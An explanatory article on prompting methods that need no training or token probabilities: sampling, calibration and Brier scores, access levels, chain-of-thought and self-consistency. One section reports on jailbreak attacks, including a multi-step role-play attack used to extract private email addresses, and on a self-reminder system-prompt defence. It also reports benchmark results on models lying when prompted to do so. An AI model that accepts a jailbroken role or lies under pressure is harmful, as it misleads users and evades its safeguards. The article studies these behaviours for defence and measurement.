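# Prompting methods that need no training and no token probabilities, and how far a model's stated probabilities can be trusted

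## How a language model produces text, and how its probabilities are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. People who use these assistants usually type a request, called the prompt, and read an answer without seeing any of the probabilities. Researchers have developed techniques that change only the wording of the prompt or the number of times someone sends it, and that use only the text that comes back. Some aim to get more varied answers, others aim to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and several ask the model to write probabilities in its reply. How far those written probabilities can be trusted depends a good deal on how they relate to the probabilities inside the network, which come from a fairly simple procedure.

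### Tokens and the generation loop

Language models work on tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The same word can be a different token if it is capitalized or has a space in front, as with "red", "Red" and " red". Words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

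A language model generates text one token at a time. The network takes all the tokens so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands. A separate step picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. These two steps repeat until the token picked is a special one that marks the end of the response. In Jurafsky and Martin's running example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token has a probability of 0.44 of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the". Once "all" is added, the probabilities change, and "the" becomes the most likely next token at 0.77.

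Some models, which their makers call reasoning models, generate many tokens before the answer. The model produces these tokens with the same loop, but the user does not see them as part of the answer.

### From logits to probabilities

What the network computes for each candidate token is at first only a score, the logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one, which makes it positive, and dividing by the total, which makes them sum to 1. With a setting T, the temperature, the formula for token i with logit z_i is:

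p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)]

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. At T = 1 this is the plain softmax.

Suppose the text so far is "Tell me a joke about" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials are 54.598, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 62.987.

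| Candidate token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| cats | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| lawyers | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the token that was already most likely, without changing the order of the candidates. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.95 at temperature 0.1, while at temperature 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25.

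The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that logits are the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant shared by all tokens, so adding 5 to all three scores in the table would leave every probability unchanged. Interfaces that reveal token probabilities to outside users generally report their logarithms, called log-probabilities. For "coffee" at temperature 1, the log-probability is ln 0.665, or about −0.41.

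The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate step chooses a token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable and, over a long text, dull. Most systems sample instead. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. In the example, "coffee" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "cats" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "lawyers" covers the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.72 selects "cats".

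Providers often remove unlikely tokens before sampling, because a real vocabulary has thousands of them, and over a few hundred draws one would almost certainly come up and derail the text. The most common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep "coffee" and "cats" in this example, drop "lawyers", and rescale the remaining two probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269. The frequencies a user would observe therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as on the network.

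The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each token in a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, that exact sentence has a probability of only about 0.12.

### Base models, post-training and the repeated joke

Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on many instructions paired with suitable responses. They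 then collect judgements, from people or other models, about which of two responses is better, and adjust the network to make responses like the preferred one more probable. Developers usually then train current models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward correct solutions. All of these stages change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its logits, so they also change the probabilities.

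One common side effect is mode collapse: the post-trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, although many others would do as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate it with five separate requests for a joke about coffee. All five replies are the same joke:

> Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!

A user who asks once would notice nothing wrong, because the joke is acceptable. The problem shows only when one user asks repeatedly or many users compare their answers.

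The copies can differ in wording. Zhang and colleagues also print three replies to a request for a story about a bear. In each, an old bear ambles through a misty or autumnal landscape along a path it has walked for years. The details differ (fifteen years in two of the stories, twenty winters in the other), but a reader would call it one story. *PRISM* (2026) defines the collapse by meaning, as output concentrated on a small set of familiar kinds of answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to human raters' preference for familiar text.

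Under the softmax formula, raising the temperature can have little effect when one token's logit is far above the others. If the logit of "coffee" in the example is 12 instead of 2 and the others are unchanged, its probability is 0.99998 at temperature 1 and still above 0.99 at temperature 2, which is already a high setting. With a real vocabulary, a temperature high enough for the model to sample the other two candidates again would also make it sample many nonsensical tokens.

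### Two numbers that go by one name

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and the percent chance that its answer is right, and the model replies "Canberra, 90%". Two quite different things here could be called "the model's probability".

One is the token probability, which the network computed for the token "Canberra" after reading the prompt, say 0.97. If the name takes two tokens, the figure is the product of two such probabilities. The network computes this number whether or not anyone asks about it, but the user can see it only if the provider's interface shows it.

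The other number, the 90%, is part of the text the model wrote. The network computed logits for every possible next token, and the sampling step drew "90", just as it had drawn "Canberra". At that point "90" might have had a probability of 0.4 and "95" a probability of 0.3, so a second run could easily end in "95%". No step in the loop copies the 0.97 into the reply. Training may have made the written figure follow the internal one, but whether it has must be measured. A probability that the model writes because the prompt asked for one is usually called a verbalised probability. When it concerns the correctness of the model's own answer, as it does here, it is called a verbalised confidence.

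ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, draw the same line between methods that read uncertainty from the token probabilities and methods that prompt for it. They also allow that a written figure may partly reflect the phrasing of the prompt, or mere compliance with the instruction to give a number.

A language model learns its token probabilities from text, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical of that text. Aboulalaâ stresses that the pretraining objective does not refer to whether a statement is correct, and a widespread misconception can be a very probable continuation. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the token probability as the true figure and the probability the model writes out as a rough copy of it.

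The probability of one string can also differ from the probability of an answer. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same content. If their probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the answer has a probability of 0.95, although no single wording has more than 0.50. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines a model's distribution over outcomes by adding up the probabilities of all responses that state the same outcome. Someone without access to token probabilities can estimate this distribution by running the prompt many times and counting how often each outcome appears. The long-run frequencies are the model's output distribution for that prompt.

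### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. If it attaches 90% to each of a hundred answers, about ninety will be right. Calibration can be measured both for probabilities that a network computes, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and for probabilities that a language model writes, as in ConfidenceBench.

Few answers carry exactly the same probability, so researchers sort them into bins, as *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) describes, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average size of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error. If a model gives fifty answers at 90%, of which forty are right, and fifty at 60%, of which thirty-five are right, it is 10 points too high in one bin and 10 points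 too low in the other, and the expected calibration error is 0.10. The errors don't show in the overall averages, because the mean stated probability and the accuracy are both 75%. The choice of bins can also affect the result, which is one reason many researchers prefer a measure that doesn't use bins.

Calibrated probabilities are also not necessarily useful. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and writes "70%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use these probabilities to find the 30 wrong answers.

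### The Brier score

The Brier score goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, whose problem was how to grade weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that the verification of forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. In the form common today, the score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

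Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who guesses blindly on four-choice questions and honestly states 25% confidence each time will be right about a quarter of the time. Each right answer scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, and each wrong answer scores 0.25² = 0.0625. The average is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. If the same guesser stated 90% each time, the average would be 0.61.

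The expected score is best when the stated probability equals the answer's real chance of being right. If that chance is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

The second term does not depend on the stated probability. It is large when q is near one half and small when the answer is almost certainly right or wrong. A lower Brier score therefore does not necessarily mean better calibration, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues read it that way when they define the score. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.0475, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the first scores lower only because its answers are right more often.

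### Total variation distance

Calibration and the Brier score both need to know which answers were right. For many prompts there is no right answer, only a distribution that the output ought to match, such as heads half the time. Total variation distance, or TV, compares two distributions directly. For each outcome one takes the difference between the two probabilities, ignoring the sign, then adds up the differences and halves the sum:

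TV(p, q) = ½ × sum over outcomes of |p(x) − q(x)|

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a model answers A every time, the TV is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. In the joke example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives a TV of 0.20, which is the probability that "coffee" gained. The formula requires each list of probabilities to sum to 1. The softmax guarantees this, but a list that the model writes out may break this or another rule of probability, which is a failure of coherence.

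A TV estimate from a limited number of runs will usually be above 0, even when the model samples exactly from the target distribution. For example, ten flips of a fair coin rarely split five to five, and their average TV from the 50/50 target is about 0.12. With two hundred flips, the average falls to about 0.03. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the TV expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws, and report the difference.

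## What "training-free", "model-agnostic" and "no logit access" each mean

Verbalised Sampling (VS) is a prompt that asks a model for several responses, each with a probability, instead of a single response. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, write that it "is training-free, model-agnostic, and requires no logit access". These terms describe, in order, whether the method changes the model's weights, which models it runs on, and whether the user needs to see the model's logits.

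### The three definitions

A method is training-free if using it changes no model's weights. On the page for their VS software package, Zhang and colleagues explain the term as working without fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. The term covers only what the user does. VS still depends on the developer's earlier training because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a model needs some training on instructions before it can follow them. A training-free method may also still need data, which matters for several of the cases below.

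A method is model-agnostic if the same procedure runs on different models without being rebuilt for each one. On the package page, this means compatibility with GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The claim always applies to a particular class of models, which for VS is those that follow written instructions and reply in text.

"No logit access" means that the user doesn't need to see the logits or any probabilities computed from them. Log-probabilities are logits shifted by a constant, so a method that uses them isn't logit-free.

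None of these properties implies another. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tests grammar by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". This requires no training and works the same way on any model that reveals its token probabilities, but it does require access to them. Fine-tuning on example answers also works on many models, and the user doesn't need to see any logits, but it changes the model's weights.

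The third example changes no weights and reads no logits, but it needs a model that can run with its reasoning mode on or off, which many models can't do. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) run a small model on programming problems in both modes. They select the problems where reasoning changed whether the answer was right, and a larger model condenses the lessons into short advice for the prompt.

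The less access a method needs, the more models it can run on. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of *Surrogate Fidelity* because neither gives users log-probabilities. A method that needs log-probabilities can therefore work with any model architecture and still be unusable on some of the most popular models.

### Levels of access

Saying what a method needs from the interface is clearer than saying only that it doesn't need logits. Each level in this table includes the ones above it.

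| Level | What the user can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read answers | Estimates of the output distribution, from repeated runs |
| Text and sampling settings | Also set the temperature or top-p threshold | Control over how varied the answers are |
| Top few token probabilities | Also see log-probabilities for the likeliest tokens at each step | The probability of the text produced, and the odds between two listed tokens |
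| All logits | Also see the score of every token in the vocabulary | The probability of any text the user supplies |
| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the network | Internal activations, gradients and further training |

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) work at the first level, controlling only the prompt and observing only the text. They leave the temperature and similar settings at their defaults, reasoning that most users don't adjust them and often can't.

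The top few log-probabilities give the differences between the logits of the listed tokens, though not the logits themselves. As Chlenski and colleagues explain, the constant that separates log-probabilities from logits cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, their log-probabilities differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, and so do their logits. If "no" is missing from the list, the difference is unknown, and the user learns only that "no" was less likely than the last token shown. For this reason Chlenski and colleagues keep to tasks with a small set of possible answers, and expect many more missing values in open-ended ones.

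Many papers instead describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call access grey-box if it includes log-probabilities, logits, a choice of sampling settings or fine-tuning on custom data. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access may mean only that the interface returns the probability of the output. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, with no mention of probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use "white-box" for methods that read token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues would call grey-box. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a fourth category,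 "de facto white-box", for people who can run any process on a model but can't copy its parameters.

The levels in the table don't always include one another either. A provider can let customers fine-tune a model without showing them any token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out a reason to withhold these probabilities, which is that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers.

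### Borderline cases

**Worked examples in the prompt.** A user can put a few solved problems in the prompt before the new one, and the model often does better. This is training-free, though there is a serious argument that it amounts to training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that examples in the prompt have the same effect as a small change to the weights. In simplified form, one layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Without the examples the input would be a vector a, and with them it is a + d. The layer's output is then

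W(a + d) = (W + M)a, where M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

so the same output would result from removing the examples and adding M to the weights. But the computer never carries out this update. M differs from token to token, and the effect disappears once the user deletes the examples. The result also holds for any text in the prompt, including a plain instruction. If the equivalence counted as training, every prompt would be training and the term would be useless. Worked examples do need someone to supply correct answers, so the method is not free of data.

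**An automatically optimised prompt** is found by software that tries many prompts, scores each on problems with known answers, and keeps the best. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as finding the prompt with the smallest total error on labelled examples while the model's weights stay fixed. Ordinary training minimises the same kind of error by changing the weights. The paper's optimisers learn from 559 chess puzzles with solutions.

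*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) applies the term "training-free" even to a method that learns from 100 mathematics problems over three rounds. The model attempts each problem five times, compares its good and bad attempts, and writes short lessons that go into later prompts. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 67.9% to 73.3%, and the learning cost about $18. When the model practised without seeing the correct answers, it reached only 68.9%. With lessons it wrote without any practice, it scored 67.3%, slightly below its original accuracy.

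Such methods are literally training-free, since they change no weights. But most of that gain came from labelled data, and a prompt can overfit its examples just as weights can. A fair description would give the number of labelled examples and report results on problems not used to optimise the prompt.

To fine-tune a model through a provider's interface, the user uploads examples and gets back a customised model without handling the weights. This is training because the weights change, but it can still satisfy "no logit access".

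**Changing the temperature** is training-free and reveals no logits to the user, although it works by rescaling them. It isn't text-only, because it needs a setting that many chat interfaces and some models don't have. Jev 1.13, a model in the chess study that picks a move from a list instead of generating text, has no such setting. Lesort and colleagues therefore could not run SIMBA on it, since SIMBA, one of the study's six optimisers, varies the temperature to get different attempts. With VS, the prompt can instead ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10, and Zhang and colleagues find that lower thresholds give more varied answers.

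**A second model used as a judge** is part of the method if it chooses which answer the user sees. The method can still be training-free and logit-free, provided nobody trained the judge for the purpose, but a change to either model could alter its results. Zhang and colleagues use Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which is also one of the models they test, to grade the quality of poems, stories and jokes. That grading is part of their experiment, and someone using VS doesn't need it.

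A correction curve maps a model's stated confidence to how often its answers are right. If a model states 90% confidence on 200 questions with known answers and gets 150 right, a user could replace every later "90%" with 75%, and correct other stated figures the same way. This method is training-free in the sense used here because it leaves the language model unchanged. But advertising it as "needs no training" would be misleading, because the curve is itself a small statistical model fitted to data. The method works for any model that states a confidence, but each curve is specific to one model, one prompt and one kind of question, since a different model may be right 60% of the time when it states 90%.

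**Reading a displayed reasoning trace.** Some interfaces show the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning traces under black-box access, while the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) excludes "intermediate computations" from it and describes some reasoning steps as coming from internal traces. A displayed trace is generated text, like the answer, so reading it is text-only access. The method is not model-agnostic, though, because some models produce no separate trace and a provider can hide or shorten one. Asking for the reasoning as part of the answer avoids that problem.

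### Running on any model and working equally well on any model

"Model-agnostic" can be a claim about the interface, that any model can reply to the prompt in the requested form, or about the effect, that the method works on any model. The interface claim is easy to check by sending the prompt and looking at the reply. Zhang and colleagues ran VS on ten models from six developers, including specialised reasoning models, so the interface claim holds for those models. Even the interface claim has limits. Jev 1.13 could not answer a VS prompt, since it writes no text. In the confidence tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to answer many questions about the exact words of a book, mostly on copyright grounds.

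Only testing can show whether a method works equally well on every model, and a list of compatible models is no evidence of that. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt found for each of seven models and tried it on seven other models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which gave the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points.

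Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less, and in a few cases the original prompt was better. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens prompts as far as possible while keeping the output within its constraints. It finds that a prompt shortened for one model usually worked on others, but one of the prompts shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b transferred to none of the other five models. This is also an easier test than the chess study's, because a shortened prompt only has to keep working, while an optimised prompt has to improve the result.

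Evidence from Xiao and colleagues suggests that general prompts written by hand also transfer poorly between models, like the prompts above, which were all tuned to a particular model. They asked four models to produce a 0 or a 1 with a given probability, and described that probability in four equivalent ways. Stating the probability of 0 first and then that of 1 gave the most accurate frequencies of the four wordings on Llama-3.1 70B, but the least accurate on DeepSeekV3 and Qwen-2.5 72B.

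Keeping the procedure and letting it adapt to each model doesn't guarantee a gain either. On a set of web-search questions, the Youtu-Agent Team's method raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's first-attempt accuracy from 66.7% to 68.6% but lowered the smaller QwQ-32B's from 27.5% to 25.5%. VS also tends to help larger models more. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues used one template to ask 15 models for their confidence, Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models scored worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Part of that spread reflects how many questions each model got right, but a user who tested the template only on the best model would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the worst.

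A user who switches models can therefore expect a text-only method to keep running, but should measure its effect again.

### What is given up without logits

A single call that returns token probabilities can give the exact probability of the text the model produced, but without them the user has to estimate it from repeated runs. If an answer has a probability of 0.30, the estimate from 100 runs will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. Rare answers are even harder to estimate, because an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason for letting outside evaluators see log-probabilities, which would let them estimate a model's performance directly instead of from samples.

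Without logits, a user also can't score answers that the model did not give. Someone with all the logits can supply any sentence and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, even if the model would almost never write it. Hu and Levy compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences this way. A text-only user can ask the model which sentence is better, but Hu and Levy found that the replies often differ from what the probabilities indicate. Access can also end with little warning. In 2023, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two kinds of measurement on 21 models, all open, because most commercial models don't reveal their logits.

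Access to logits helps less when a model reasons in writing before it answers. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the final probabilities then describe the answer given that particular piece of reasoning. Suppose a model reaches 12 in half of its attempts at a sum and 15 in the other half, and each time gives its answer a token probability of 0.99. A single call would show 0.99 for either answer, although the model reaches each one only about half the time. The user has to run the prompt repeatedly to find that out, even with access to the logits.

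## Instructions and repeated sampling: methods that ask for no probabilities

The oldest text-only methods don't ask the model for probabilities. Some change the instructions in the prompt to get a better answer. Others send the same prompt many times and compare the replies to see how much they vary.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

A model tends to reply with a bare answer if the examples in its prompt contain only questions and final answers. In 2022 a group at Google added the working to each example and called the technique chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model should write that 3 + 2 = 5 before it answers, rather than just "5". On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the technique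 raised accuracy from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Another group soon found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helps, without any examples.

Written steps can help because the model's own text becomes part of its input, so the network can use results it has already written down. A model that starts with the final answer has no such results to use. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example picked to show the difference. Asked how much water a mixture of two fruit drinks contains, Llama-3.1-8B began with "16 liters". Its working then reached the right figure, 15, but the model continued and returned to 16.

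How much step-by-step prompting helps depends on the task. Sprague et al. (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found that it helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and that a dedicated symbolic solver does better still. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate, and found that step-by-step prompting can make models do worse too.

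The prompts also have less to add than they once did, because many newer models write out their working unprompted. Pushkin and colleagues compared three small models from 2024 on GSM8K:

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

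Human-written examples lowered the accuracy of Mathstral, which its developer trained for mathematics, by almost ten points. They raised the accuracy of Llama, which has no special training for reasoning, by 13 points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that copying the style and answer format of the examples distracts a model that already writes good solutions. Mathstral's accuracy reached 85.5% with examples it had written itself, which supports this explanation.

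The apparent gain from a step-by-step prompt depends on which direct answers it is compared with. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models for only the final answer and found that many reasoned in writing anyway. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the 29 open-weight models in the main test wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time. Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced direct answers by writing the start of each reply for the model and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of the 36 on mathematics. Step-by-step prompting raised its score on competition problems by 2.7 points over its ordinary direct answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones.

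The 16.0 figure is closer to the benefit of written reasoning, and the 2.7 figure is closer to the benefit of the prompt for someone who types questions into a chat window. A text-only user can't measure the larger figure, because that requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the reply.

Ariel and colleagues also found that five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.67 points on average when the models could reply freely, but raised it by 2.87 points when they had to answer directly. When the models could reply freely, the examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models had nearly stopped reasoning in writing.

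There is little evidence on whether step-by-step prompting helps models that always reason before they answer. *DETAIL Matters* (2025) reports that it raised the accuracy of o3-mini, a reasoning model, from 34% to 45% on vaguely worded problems and from 68% to 78% on detailed ones. But o3-mini scored below the older GPT-4 in every condition of the experiment, which is odd for a test of reasoning and makes the gain hard to rely on.

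### Self-critique

In self-critique, the model writes a draft, looks for mistakes in it, and writes a corrected version, each in response to a separate prompt. In one variant, chain-of-verification, the model checks the facts in its draft before giving its final answer. A weakness is that the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it checks the draft as when it wrote it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well four models could judge their own answers. They asked each model whether its answer was true and used the token probability of "True" as a score. (A text-only user would have to ask repeatedly and count how often the model said "True".) Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was between 0.67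 and 0.85 for wrong answers that the model changed from run to run, and between 0.53 and 0.75 for wrong answers that it repeated every time.

### System prompts for safety and honesty

A system prompt is text that an application's developer puts before or around the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. Developers use it to set the model's role and tone, and some also use it to make the model harder to misuse.

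Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, tested this against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without rules. The defence puts the user's message between two reminders. The first begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT" and tells the model not to produce harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats this after the message. Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreaks with 10 harmful requests, such as writing a blackmail letter, and ran the 580 combinations five times on each model. The attacks succeeded this often:

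| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that worked on undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, so the 67.2% is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. The fall is still large, but it was much smaller for Vicuna, whose makers did little to train it to refuse. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder only works if the model has had safety training. So although the method can be applied to any model, its effect depends on the model.

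The reminder did little harm to scores on twelve ordinary language tests. Ten scores moved by less than two points, one rose by 2.8 and one fell by 3.9. None of these tests contains harmless requests that sound harmful, so they don't measure whether the reminder makes a model refuse legitimate questions. The reminder was much less effective against a multi-step attack that first gets the model to accept a jailbroken role and then asks for private email addresses. For one group of addresses, the attack's success rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

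Researchers still compare newer defences with the reminder. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests it on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, and keeps the wording that addresses the model as ChatGPT.

Honesty is harder to test, because a false statement may only be a mistake. For each of the 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pair a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement, with a neutral question about the same fact. They ask the neutral question three times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a reply to the other prompt as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across ten widely used models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

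Ren and colleagues then added a system prompt asking the model to respond in a way "that is honest and truthful". The honesty score, the share of examples without a lie, rose by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. They also trained small additions to the same models to push their internal activations towards honesty, which raised the score by less than the prompt did for the 7B model (6.6 points) but by more for the 13B model (13.1 points). Neither method came close to eliminating lies.

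Some of the gain from the prompt may come from more evasive replies, which the score counts as free of lies. Both models also date from 2023, so it is unclear how much the prompt would help a current model.

### Estimating a frequency from repeated runs

Asking the same question three times, as Ren and colleagues do, is a very small sample of the model's output distribution. The statistics are those of a coin. If the true frequency of an answer is p and a user makes n independent runs, each in a new conversation, the standard error of the observed frequency is

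standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Suppose 14 of 20 runs name Canberra. The estimated frequency is 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.50 to 0.90, so 20 runs barely establish that Canberra is the answer the model gives most of the time. To get the margin down to 0.05, the user needs

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 runs

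A user with no idea of the frequency should plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, which takes 385.

The formula fails when an answer never appears. Zero occurrences in 20 runs would give a standard error of 0, as if the answer were certain never to appear. A better approach is to find the highest rate at which 20 misses in a row would still be plausible. An answer with rate r is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If an answer doesn't appear in 20 runs, its rate is therefore probably below 15%. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without the answer.

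Rare behaviour matters more when someone can keep trying. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes the most frequent answer from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is what matters to an attacker. If every jailbreak attempt against ChatGPT with the reminder had an independent 19.3% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 66% of the time, about the same rate as a single attempt without the reminder. Repeating a single prompt would probably do less well on average, because some prompts nearly always fail and others nearly always work.

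Repeated runs are also no substitute for more questions. Suppose a model always gets the same half of all questions right and the rest wrong. A tester who runs 50 randomly chosen questions 20 times each might treat the 1,000 replies as independent and calculate a standard error of 0.016 for the model's accuracy. The real standard error is 0.07, because the repeats add no information beyond the first run of the 50 questions.

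### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues turned repetition into a way of getting better answers, which they call self-consistency:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample m replies at a temperature above zero.
3. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

If a₁ to aₘ are the final answers, the method returns the answer a with the largest count:

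â = argmaxₐ (𝟏[a₁ = a] + 𝟏[a₂ = a] + … + 𝟏[aₘ = a])

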